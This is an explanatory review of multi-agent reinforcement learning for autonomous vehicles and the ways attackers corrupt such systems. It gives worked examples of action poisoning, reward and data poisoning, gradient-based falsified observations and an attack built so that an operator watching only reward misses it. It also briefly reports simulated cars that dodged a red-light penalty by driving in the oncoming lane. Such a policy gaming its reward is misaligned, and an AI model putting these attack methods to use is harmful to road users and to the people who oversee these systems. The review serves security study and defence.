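# Security of multi-agent reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: attacks on observations, actions, rewards and training data, and the defences against each

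## What is a cooperative driving agent, and how does it learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the method to several learners in one environment. It suits traffic because the right moment to change lanes, for example, depends on what neighbouring drivers do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) surveys its use for vehicles that merge, travel in convoy or cross junctions without signals. An attacker can tamper with a vehicle's observations, commands, rewards or training data, or drive a hostile car among the others. How much harm this does depends a good deal on how the vehicles learned.

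A cooperative driving agent is a vehicle controlled by a policy that developers trained together with the policies of other vehicles. The policy is a learned rule, now almost always a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into an action such as braking or moving one lane to the left. The word "cooperative" describes this joint training and does not guarantee considerate driving. Many such agents earn reward only for their own progress and safety, and they learn to give way because collisions reduce their reward too.

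### One time step at a highway merge

In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) had automated vehicles on the ramp and the through lane learn together to get as much traffic as possible through the merge, among human-driven cars. A simplified merge with invented numbers is enough to show the learning loop.

Car A is on the ramp at 20 metres per second. Car B is on the through lane, slightly behind, at 25 metres per second. At the start of the step, which in many simulators lasts a tenth of a second, A receives an observation containing its own speed, the distance to the end of the ramp, and the positions and speeds of the cars in sensor range. This is usually only part of the true state, because a lorry may hide the next car and no sensor measures B's planned route. A message from B adds some of the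 missing information by giving its planned action, which is to slow down. A's policy then assigns probabilities to the available actions, say 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking, and samples one, in this case accelerating.

The executed action is what the vehicle or simulator carries out, and it can differ from the action the policy chose even when there is no attack. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned speed controller for real cars, with a limiter that kept each new speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. If that average was 50 mph and the network output 62 mph, the car's cruise control received 55 mph. Some developers introduce such differences on purpose. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and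 Matiisen (2026) multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1 during training. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics.

The simulator now moves all the cars forward and returns a reward, perhaps 0.3 for progress with a safe gap, or a large negative number for a crash. The training program records the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The recorded action is usually the one the agent chose, while the reward and the next observation result from the one the car executed. This does no harm as long as the two actions are close.

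The policy update comes last. Many algorithms use a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The comparison that drives learning is the advantage, which Donatus, Ter and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, give in its simplest form as

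advantage = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose that the critic valued A's position at 5.0 before the step and at 6.0 after it, with γ at 0.9. The advantage is then 0.3 + 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.7. Accelerating turned out better than expected, so the update makes it more probable in similar situations. Training consists of repeating this cycle many millions of times, and B is learning all the while.

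### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Following *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), with slightly simplified notation, it is a tuple

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩.

I is the set of agents, here the cars, and S is the set of true states of the road. Aᵢ is the set of actions open to car i. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s turns into s′ when the cars take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Ωᵢ is the set of observations that car i might receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. The discount factor γ is the same as before. Car i has a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where the history hᵢ contains only what that car has observed and done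 so far. Solving the problem means finding the set of local policies π that maximises the expected discounted reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

All the cars act at once, each using its own partial view of the road. Their combined actions change the state of the road, and the team receives one score.

Much driving research does not give all agents this single score. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) explains that agents in a Dec-POMDP all have the same reward function, and that the more general model without this condition is a partially observable stochastic game. Chen and colleagues used local rewards in their merging task, and other systems let every car pursue its own score. A car with its own score has reason to yield only as far as yielding raises that score, while a shared score also rewards it when a neighbour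 gets through.

### Shared information in training, local information on the road

Cars that learn only from their own observations have difficulty because they cannot tell whether a bad outcome came from their own action or a neighbour's. The common remedy is centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an offline phase, typically in a simulator, in which the learning program may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value. At the merge, the critic that evaluates A's acceleration could receive B's exact position and action even while a lorry blocks A's view. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the policy drives the car using only that car's own history.

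Developers often add parameter sharing, in which all the cars run copies of one network and each copy receives its own car's observation. Chen and colleagues used it, and so did *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), where one policy controlled up to 64 agents in each scene. Sharing greatly reduces computation because every car's experience improves the same network. For the same reason, anything that distorts one car's experience can affect the policy that all of them use.

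### The algorithms

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a single-agent algorithm that combines a policy with a critic, as in the merge example. Its distinguishing feature is that it discourages large changes to the policy. For each stored action, it calculates the ratio of the new probability to the old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a set range, commonly 20% either side of 1. If accelerating had an old probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the incentive to raise that probability ends at 0.6. PPO collects experience with its current policy, uses it for a few updates and then discards it.

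There are two common ways to apply PPO to a group of agents. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a policy and a critic that both work from local observations, and treats the other cars as part of the environment. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the local policy but gives the critic shared information during training.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) was introduced in 2017. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) credits it with prompting much of the later research on controlling fleets. Each agent's policy outputs a single action, such as an exact acceleration, rather than a set of probabilities. Each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents. MADDPG stores past experience in a replay buffer and reuses it, so one bad record can affect many updates.

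Coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO) concerns the balance between selfishness and consideration. It trains each car on a mixture of rewards,

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of nearby cars.

At φ = 0° a car counts only its own reward, and at 90° it counts only its neighbours' reward. Suppose that braking to let someone in lowers a car's own reward by 0.2 and raises its neighbours' by 0.6 on average. At 0° the car scores −0.2 and learns not to brake. At 45° its combined reward is about +0.28, so it learns to make room. An outer learning loop adjusts φ to raise the reward of the whole population.

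### The simulators

Nearly all of this learning happens in simulation, because untrained agents crash. SUMO simulates traffic across large road networks and represents vehicles by high-level quantities such as position and speed. MetaDrive generates a practically unlimited variety of road layouts and runs fast because it gives agents compact lists of numbers instead of detailed images. CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with weather, pedestrians, cameras and lidar. Zhang and colleagues describe all three in detail. Security experiments also often use highway-env, a small Python package with simple scenes such as a highway, a merge, a roundabout and a junction.

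A policy trained in a given simulator may have learned alone or alongside other learners. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), researchers typically use CARLA to train one vehicle amid rule-based traffic, although it can host several learners. Newer, faster simulators such as Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive support training many vehicles at once, often through self-play, in which copies of one policy learn by driving among each other. Attacking a single learner in CARLA is therefore a different experiment from attacking a jointly trained group, even on the same streets.

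### Why learning together changes security

From A's point of view, B's behaviour is part of how the world works. If B's policy is π_B, then what A experiences as the effect of its own action is an average over what B might do:

T_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ π_B(a_B | h_B) × T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B),

where the sum runs over B's possible actions. Change π_B, and A's world changes although nobody has touched A. During training this makes the environment unstable, a difficulty that every survey of the field mentions. After training it creates a dependence. A's policy suits the neighbours it grew up with, and a faulty or hostile vehicle is a neighbour of another kind.

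Sisask and colleagues demonstrated this dependence by placing two copies of one policy on a collision course at junctions and roundabouts in 63 simulated scenes. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the yielding changed in only one scene. The copies were evidently using their own convention to decide which car should yield, and a human driver would have no reason to share it.

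Training logs from the same project suggest that one careless driver is enough to make a collision more likely. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle a random weight between 0 and 1 that scaled its penalty for colliding with another vehicle. About one vehicle in ten had a weight below 0.1. In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved such a vehicle, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, presumably because one vehicle can do only so much to prevent a crash. These vehicles were merely indifferent to collisions, and one that sought them out might do more harm.

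Larger-scale and more varied training may reduce the problem. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. They randomised the rewards so that some drivers were cautious and a few would drive against the flow of traffic, and no agent could observe another's goals or style. They then tested the policy on recorded real-world scenes in Waymax, where a simple car-following model controlled the other vehicles. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Sisask and colleagues used broadly the same method with networks a tenth of the size and far less simulated experience, so some of the fragility they found may come from short training.

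In Gigaflow's best-known result, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but it drove only among copies of itself, all set to put safety first. The figure measures how well these copies drive together and is weak evidence of how safely the policy would drive among uncooperative vehicles.

Part of the dependence is physical. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track and stop-and-go waves formed. When one car switched to a hand-designed smoothing controller, the variation in speed fell by 50% to 80%. A vehicle with that much influence over the cars behind it could presumably also make their speeds vary more.

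### How far have these policies left the simulator?

The largest road test to date of learned traffic-smoothing controllers took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022, under a project called CIRCLES. On the test's final day, 100 Nissan Rogues drove on Interstate 24 with a controller that set the speed and following distance of their adaptive cruise control. Jang and colleagues trained the controller with single-agent PPO. In the simulator, one learning car followed a recorded speed profile, with a line of modelled human drivers behind it. The reward counted the whole line's fuel consumption, so the controller had a cooperative purpose, but it never learned alongside other learning agents. On the road, the cars received target speeds from a central server and did not exchange messages with each other.

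In a simulation with real highway data, controlling 4% of the vehicles improved fuel economy by 9.1%. The benefit was harder to establish on the road. The researchers had no way of knowing what traffic would have done without their cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. The closer ones varied less in speed and burned less fuel, which is consistent with the controlled cars smoothing traffic but does not prove it. The controlled cars also depended on a shared speed server, which was offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday of the test week. On the Thursday it answered slowly or not at all, a fault that affected the whole fleet at once.

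Multi-agent learning has reached public roads in another form, as part of the road infrastructure. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) concerns jointly trained controllers that decide what speed limits a highway should display to human drivers.

The strongest published results for policies that steer and brake in full traffic come from simulators. Gigaflow's training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. Merging was among the harder skills. When an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway, every car got through reliably only after about 100 billion recorded steps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that all their work was in simulation, that it largely left out perception, and that claims about the physical world must wait until there are methods for transferring the policies to real vehicles.

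In 2026, Sisask and colleagues trained simulated cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, because they intend to deploy a policy there. They report that collision rates remain too high, that some cars avoided the penalty for running a red light by crossing in the oncoming lane, and that their training assumed perfect observation of every nearby object. *SPACeR* (2025) names the divergence of self-play policies from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for real-world use. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) addresses this by adding a small amount of recorded human driving to the training.

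It is unclear whether joint training always produces a better driver. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learner in mixed traffic with self-play versions that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Across six simulated evaluations, the self-play versions performed about as well on average, with no consistent advantage, despite receiving twice as many training updates. The self-driving truck developer Plus says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it uses self-play to prepare its trucks for rare and dangerous combinations of events, but a company's description of its own training cannot replace measurements of how the trucks behave around other vehicles on the road.

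## Where can an attacker interfere, and where does action poisoning fit?

Five features are enough to compare the published attacks on the learning loop: what the attacker changes, when, with what knowledge, within what limits and for what purpose.

### Five features of an attack

The channel is the part of the loop that the attacker changes. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers 86 studies, uses c(o) for changes to observations, c(a) for actions, c(r) for rewards and c(E) for the environment. Changing the environment can mean painting a pattern on the road or adding a malicious agent to the traffic. The survey uses m, for monitoring, when the attacker only watches, for example to copy a policy from its visible behaviour.

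A training-time attack interferes while the agents are still learning, and the harmful behaviour they learn stays in the network after the attacker has gone. A run-time attack targets a finished policy and normally needs the attacker to keep interfering. Cars already on public roads may also face training-time attacks, because manufacturers may periodically update their policies, as Demontis and colleagues note. If they train the update on data from the road, anyone who corrupts that data is carrying out a training-time attack.

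A white-box attacker knows the policy's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. White-box attacks tend to be the most effective, but *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls complete knowledge of a deployed policy impractical. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they give an upper limit on the damage. An attacker without such knowledge often trains a surrogate, a substitute policy that resembles the target, and hopes that whatever fools the surrogate also fools the target. Training a surrogate from scratch requires access to the original training environment, which is a demanding requirement.

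Labels for what an attacker knows, such as "black-box", vary even between papers by the same researchers, so two results with the same label may rest on different assumptions. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, describe a black-box attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm but has a target policy, meaning the behaviour the attacker wants the agents to learn. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call an attacker with the same knowledge grey-box, and keep "black-box" for one who must also work out which target policy would be most useful.

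The usual limit on an observation attack is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change permitted. If ε is half a metre, an attacker could report a car 20 metres away as 19.6 metres away, but not as 19. Besides this limit on magnitude, *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) describes limits on tempo, which is when the attacker strikes, and scope, which is the parts of the observation that change. For example, an attacker might alter only the reported speed of car B, by at most two metres per second, in one time step out of ten. For attacks on messages, the choice of victim also matters. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) tested methods for choosing the victim, the message and the moment, along with new attack objectives, and found that these made attacks more effective in half of 30 scenarios.

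In training, the running total is more informative than the size of any single change. For an attacker who swaps actions, Liu and Lai defined two totals in 2021:

attack cost = number of steps in which the executed action differs from the chosen one,

attack loss = number of steps in which the chosen action differs from the target policy.

In later work, they add these up over all agents and include the size of any change to the rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if both totals grow more slowly than the number of training steps. The attacker then interferes in a shrinking share of the steps, and the agents follow the target policy in nearly every step.

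An attacker may simply want the agents to drive badly, or may want them to follow a complete target policy. The attacker can also express the goal as a reward function and look for the behaviour that maximises it. For example, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who wants to harm car A can use 1 minus A's reward.

### Where the two surveys disagree

The surveys by Standen and colleagues (ACM Computing Surveys, 2025) and by Demontis and colleagues are natural starting points for this subject, but they divide it differently.

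| Feature | Demontis and colleagues | Standen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | observation, state, action, reward, environment | observation, action, altered message, new malicious message, behaviour of another agent |
| Time | training and run time | run time only |
| Knowledge | white-box, grey-box, black-box | white-box, black-box, none |
| Budget | not a category of its own | magnitude, tempo, scope |
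| Goal | violation of integrity, availability or privacy | untargeted, or aimed at an action, a state or a reward |

The timing of an attack matters most for action poisoning. Standen and colleagues' "action perturbation" category covers only changes to the actions of a finished policy, and their scheme has no place for action poisoning. Demontis and colleagues use the label c(a) for both and record the timing separately, so they can list the 2021 attack by Liu and Lai as a change to actions during training. Their overview gives the same label to another 2021 attack, by Rakhsha and colleagues, although they describe that attack in the text as changing rewards.

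Demontis and colleagues criticise the survey by Standen and colleagues for addressing "a narrow subset of multi-agent systems". This doesn't seem to match the survey's contents, which also include a long review of single-agent attacks. Its omission of training-time attacks is the more serious gap.

Standen and colleagues handle attacks on messages better than Demontis and colleagues do. They separate altering a message in transit from sending a new one, and they expect the altered message to be harder to defend against because it appears to come from a trusted sender. Demontis and colleagues have no separate category for messages and classify an attack on vehicle communications as a change to the perceived state, which loses an important distinction for cars that tell each other their planned actions.

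The two surveys also classify attackers' goals differently. Demontis and colleagues classify them by the security property the attacker violates. If an attacker makes an agent learn a target policy, they count this as a loss of availability, because the agent never learns the legitimate policy. If the malicious policy applies only in certain places, such as roundabouts, they count it as a loss of integrity. The boundary is thin, since two cars that learn always to yield at merges would lose availability if merging was their whole task, but integrity if it was one task among many. Standen and colleagues classify goals by what the attacker is trying to influence. Their scheme is easier to apply to a single manoeuvre but has no term for a lasting change to the policy.

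Other papers use fewer categories. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by the type of perturbation and the target. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* sorts them only by timing and the attacker's knowledge, and calls all training-time attacks "data poisoning", including those that don't alter stored data.

Neither survey helps much in finding action poisoning attacks on driving agents. Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks tested on driving tasks. Only three take place during training, and these manipulate rewards, the positions and speeds of cars, or the behaviour of a nearby car. The list omits *Locality-Based Action-Poisoning Attack against the Continuous Control of an Autonomous Driving Model*, by An, Yang and Choi (2024), which applies action poisoning to jointly trained driving agents.

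### Four meanings of "action attack"

Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary, because researchers use "action attack" and similar terms for four different things.

In action poisoning, in the sense that Liu and Lai introduced in 2021, an attacker replaces the agent's chosen action with a different one before it reaches the environment during training. The agent then learns from the result without knowing about the swap. An and colleagues use the term the same way.

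An actuation attack changes the steering or acceleration command of a policy that has finished training. It may push the car off course, but it does not change the policy itself. Standen and colleagues call this action perturbation and found only five papers on it, all of which model a single agent. In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues study such attacks on two kinds of driving agent, one with a conventional modular pipeline and one with a deep reinforcement learning policy.

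In research on backdoors, "action poisoning" can mean rewriting the action stored beside a trigger in the training record, so that the agent learns to misbehave when the trigger appears. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes MARNet, a 2022 backdoor attack on cooperative agents, as having separate modules for the trigger, "action poisoning" and reward tampering. Liu and Lai use the same term, but the purpose here is to plant hidden behaviour that stays dormant until somebody activates it.

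Finally, an attacker can act through a vehicle of their own. In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025), some background cars learn to disrupt automated vehicles while complying with safety rules. Such a vehicle changes the traffic that the victim has to deal with, without altering the victim's commands.

Some attacks combine these types. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns an attacker who controls one agent while another is still learning. The victim learns the wrong policy without the attacker altering any signals or records, because the attacker's agent is part of the world it learns from. This is a training-time attack carried out through an adversarial vehicle. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) plant a backdoor triggered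 by the path of one or more other vehicles. The attacker has to corrupt the training data first and later make those vehicles follow the trigger path. When a paper reports an "action attack", it therefore helps to check whose action the attacker changes and whether any agent is still learning from it.

### Why action poisoning needs no false observation or reward

In Liu and Lai's model the attacker sits between the agent and the environment. The agent is in state s and chooses action a. The attacker may replace a with another available action, ã. The environment then responds to ã, with

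reward r drawn around R(s, ã), and next state s′ drawn from P(s′ | s, ã),

where R is the average reward and P is the transition function. The agent does not know about the swap, so it stores (s, a, r, s′). Three of these four entries are correct. The state was s, the reward was the proper one for what happened, and s′ is where the car really ended up. Only the link between the chosen action and its consequences is false.

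Suppose car A chooses to brake, but the attacker makes the simulator accelerate it into car B. A's sensors report the collision accurately, and the reward function correctly assigns a large penalty. The training program attributes the penalty to A's recorded choice, "brake", and makes braking less likely in similar situations. Checking the sensors or the reward function would reveal no fault. Comparing the chosen and executed actions would reveal the swap, but training records usually omit the executed action.

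The same swap could cause the same collision after training has ended, but the policy would no longer be updated, so the car would not learn to avoid braking. Action poisoning is therefore a training-time attack.

An attacker who poisons actions needs less access than many others. Liu and Lai point out that the attacker only has to hijack the communication between agent and environment, without breaking into either. If training runs on a single computer, though, somebody able to intercept actions could perhaps intercept rewards as well, which would make this advantage smaller. The attacker also has less power than one who changes rewards and can set them to any number. Swapping actions only lets the attacker show the agent the consequences of another available action, which limits the target policies the attacker can make the agent learn.

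### One merge, attacked in four ways

A small example with invented numbers shows the differences. Car A is on the ramp and car B is on the through lane. Each chooses Go or Yield at the same time, and both receive the same team reward. The reward is 10 if A goes and B yields, and 8 if A yields and B goes. If both yield, they lose time and earn 2. If both go, they crash and earn −20. Without interference, the cars should learn that one goes and the other yields. The attacker wants both to yield.

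The table shows the true rewards and the rewards that the cars appear to earn under two of the attacks.

| Chosen actions (A, B) | True reward | With reward poisoning | With action poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Yield | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Yield, Go | 8 | 8 | −20 |
| Yield, Yield | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Go, Go | −20 | −20 | −20 |

In an observation attack, the cars have already learned to merge properly. The attacker falsifies each car's observations so that the other car appears to be going. Yielding is the right response to that observation, since going would mean a crash, so both cars yield and earn 2 instead of 10. Their policies have not changed, so they merge normally again once the falsification ends, and the attacker has to falsify observations for every merge it wants to spoil.

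Reward poisoning changes what the cars learn. The attacker raises the reward for (Yield, Yield) from 2 to 11 and leaves the other rewards alone. If B yields, A now earns 11 by yielding and 10 by going. If B goes, A earns 8 by yielding and −20 by going. If A yields, B earns 11 by yielding and 8 by going. If A goes, B earns 10 by yielding and −20 by going. Yielding is better for each car whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's choice.

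Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make it the aim of their attack and require the target action to win by at least a small margin ι:

reward(target action, others' actions) ≥ reward(any other action, others' actions) + ι.

With a margin of 1, the reward for (Yield, Yield) must be at least 11, because A could otherwise earn 10. Raising it by 9 is enough, and no smaller total change to the table would work.

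In live training, the attacker has to add 9 every time the cars earn the false 11, which happens more often as they learn to yield. Lowering the 10 and the 8 to 1 would also make yielding dominant, and the attacker would have no rewards left to change once the cars stopped going. The smallest change to the table therefore doesn't always lead to the smallest total change over a training run.

In action poisoning, the attacker changes the cars' actions but not their rewards. Whenever either car chooses Go, the attacker makes both go, and they crash in the simulator. Choosing Go therefore always appears to earn −20. Choosing Yield earns 2 if the other car also chooses Yield, and −20 if it doesn't. If each car starts by choosing Go half the time, Yield earns −9 on average, which is much better than −20, so both cars begin to yield more.

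The attacker swaps actions less often as the cars learn. At the start, exactly one car chooses Go in half of all merges, and the attacker has to change the other car's action. If both choose Go, they crash without the attacker intervening. By the time each car goes in only 1% of merges, the attacker intervenes in about 2% of them, and the swaps stop once both cars have learned to yield. After training, the two cars would still wait for each other on the road with no attacker present, and earn the true reward of 2. Further training without the attacker could correct this if the cars sometimes tried Go, because going while the other yields would earn 10 or 8 again.

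In this simple version, if B always goes, A earns −20 whatever it chooses and has no reason to start yielding. Liu and Lai's method for several learners removes the tie by randomising the swaps. When only one car chooses Go, the attacker makes both cars yield with probability 3/4 and both go with probability 1/4, which gives an average reward of −3.5. When both choose Go, each outcome has probability 1/2 and the average is −9. When both yield, the attacker changes nothing and each car earns 2. Yielding is now better by 5.5 on average, whatever the other car chooses. The method requires an outcome worse than the target to swap in, so an attacker who wanted both cars to go could not use it, because no outcome is worse than the crash.

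In the last variant, data poisoning, the cars learn from a stored log that the attacker edits before training starts. Suppose the log contains 100 merges, 25 for each pair of actions. The attacker adds 9 to the reward in each of the 25 entries where both cars yielded, a total change of 25 × 9 = 225 reward units. The cars then learn from the same false table as under reward poisoning, but the attacker edits the log only once and need not be present during training. Wu and colleagues call this reward poisoning because the attacker changes the rewards, but it is also data poisoning because those rewards are in the stored log.

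The total depends on how the log stores rewards and how cautious the learner is. If the log stores a separate reward for each car, A's reward has to rise by 9 but B's only by 7, because B could earn at most 8 by going. The total is then 25 × (9 + 7) = 400. A cautious learner treats each average in the log as uncertain, so the attacker has to make yielding look better even in the worst case the uncertainty allows. If every average could be off by 1 either way, a shared reward would have to rise by 11 in each entry, for a total of 275.

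Wu and colleagues prove that if some combination of actions never appears in the logged data, then for some learners, no change to the rewards can guarantee the target policy.

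## How do falsified observations mislead cooperating vehicles?

Most observation attacks use a technique from image recognition, where small, carefully chosen changes to pixels can make a neural network misread a picture.

### The gradient-sign attack

Suppose that car A decides whether to brake by calculating

score = −0.8 × gap + 0.5 × closing speed + 0.3 × neighbour's braking signal,

and brakes when the score is positive. All three inputs run from 0 to 1, and the last one comes from car B, which reports how hard it is braking. With inputs of (0.5, 0.7, 0.3), the score is −0.40 + 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.04, and A brakes.

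The attacker may shift each input by up to ε = 0.1. The gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of each input, and for this simple rule it equals the weights, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. To lower the score, the attacker raises the gap and lowers the other two inputs. A now receives (0.6, 0.6, 0.2), the score is −0.48 + 0.30 + 0.06 = −0.12, and A does not brake. The total drop is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16, so any ε above 0.025 would have made the score negative.

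The general form is the fast gradient sign method,

õ = o + ε × sign(∇J(o)),

where o is the true observation, õ the false one, and J whatever the attacker wants to increase (here, minus the braking score). The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient ∇J, so every input with any influence moves by the full ε.

A neural network's gradient changes as its inputs move, so one large step can overshoot. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

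oₖ₊₁ = clip(oₖ + α × sign(∇J(oₖ))).

The clip function keeps each input within ε of its true value and inside its valid range. For the braking rule, ten steps of 0.01 give the same result as one step of 0.1. Even for real networks, the gain from taking more steps can be modest. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* normally uses ten steps, but an earlier version reports satisfactory results with one.

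When there are many inputs, random noise moves the score much less than an attacker's chosen shifts of the same size. If A's three inputs each shift up or down by 0.1 at random, A still fails to brake in three of the eight possible combinations. But with 100 equally weighted inputs, most random shifts cancel out, and the attacker's chosen shifts typically move the score about ten times as far as random ones.

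The budget also limits how long the attack can work. If the gap shrinks by 0.05 per time step and nothing else changes, the true score rises by 0.04 per step. The attacker can subtract at most 0.16, so A brakes once the true score exceeds 0.16, which is four steps late and at a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Whether this causes a crash depends on how much room A had to begin with.

### Errors that spread, and neighbours that compensate

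Now suppose the attacker leaves A alone and falsifies B's observations so that B does not brake. B truthfully reports a braking signal of 0. A's score becomes −0.40 + 0.35 = −0.05, and A does not brake either. Its input has changed by 0.3, three times the perturbation budget, although everything A senses and hears is accurate. (Forging B's message would have the same effect.)

The best vehicle to attack may therefore not be the one the attacker wants to crash. Papers differ in how they choose targets. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares small changes to every agent with larger changes to one. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for the vulnerable agents in large teams, and its method did more damage than attacking the agents with the most connections.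 The best target can also change over time, so *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (2024) recalculates which agents are critical as the situation develops.

Neighbouring vehicles can also limit the damage. If A fails to brake, B may notice and make room. An attacker who assumes that the other vehicles won't react can waste effort causing errors that they easily correct.

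### MinMax: planning for the neighbours' response

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) built this compensation into an attack called MinMax. It targets safety-constrained agents, which learn to maximise a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that such constraints can make agents easier to attack, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable. Their experiments don't test this directly, because they attacked only safety-constrained agents.

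The attacker has white-box access to the policies and critics and changes the observations of m randomly chosen agents, each by at most ε. The attacker tries to raise the team's safety cost without lowering its reward, so that an operator who monitors only the reward does not notice the attack.

In the first stage, the attacker decides what the attacked agents should do. It looks for the joint action that scores highest on a critic after the other agents have responded as well as they can:

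maximise over a_M the minimum over ν of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν).

Here a_M stands for the actions of the attacked agents, a_U for the normal actions of the others, and ν for the others' response, which the attacker assumes to be small. Q is the critic's estimate. One variant, MinMax-C, uses the critic for safety cost. The other, MinMax-R, uses the critic for reward. This can also lead to danger because highly rewarded actions are often close to the safety limit.

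The minimum matters because B can offset some of the harm. In an invented example, making A accelerate adds 10 to the predicted safety cost, but B can remove 8 of that by braking. Making A drift sideways adds 6, of which B can remove only 1. An attacker who ignores B chooses acceleration and raises the cost by a net 2, while MinMax chooses the drift and raises it by 5. MinMax also selects the actions of all attacked agents together, because a junction may be safe for either of two cars to enter alone but dangerous if both enter.

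In the second stage, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to find false observations, within the budget, that bring each attacked agent's action as close as possible to its target.

Zhu and colleagues call the neighbours' reaction cooperative resistance. They prove that when a team is exactly at its safety limit, the unattacked agents can cancel any small increase in cost to a first approximation, provided that their actions affect the cost at all. The proof assumes that these agents choose their best response immediately, whereas a trained policy can react only after it has observed the deviation. The idea may still be useful, because modelling the resistance at a simulated road junction improved predictions of how the other cars changed their actions in the next step, especially when the danger was high.

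Most of the published numbers come from a different simulation, in which six agents control parts of two robot hands that turn objects. The safety cost counts the moments when one finger bends too far. The table gives the average cost per episode for four learning algorithms, with three of the six agents under attack and ε = 0.06. Max-Cost is an older attack that also uses the cost critic but does not account for the neighbours' response.

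| Victims' algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Max-Cost | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 50.1 |

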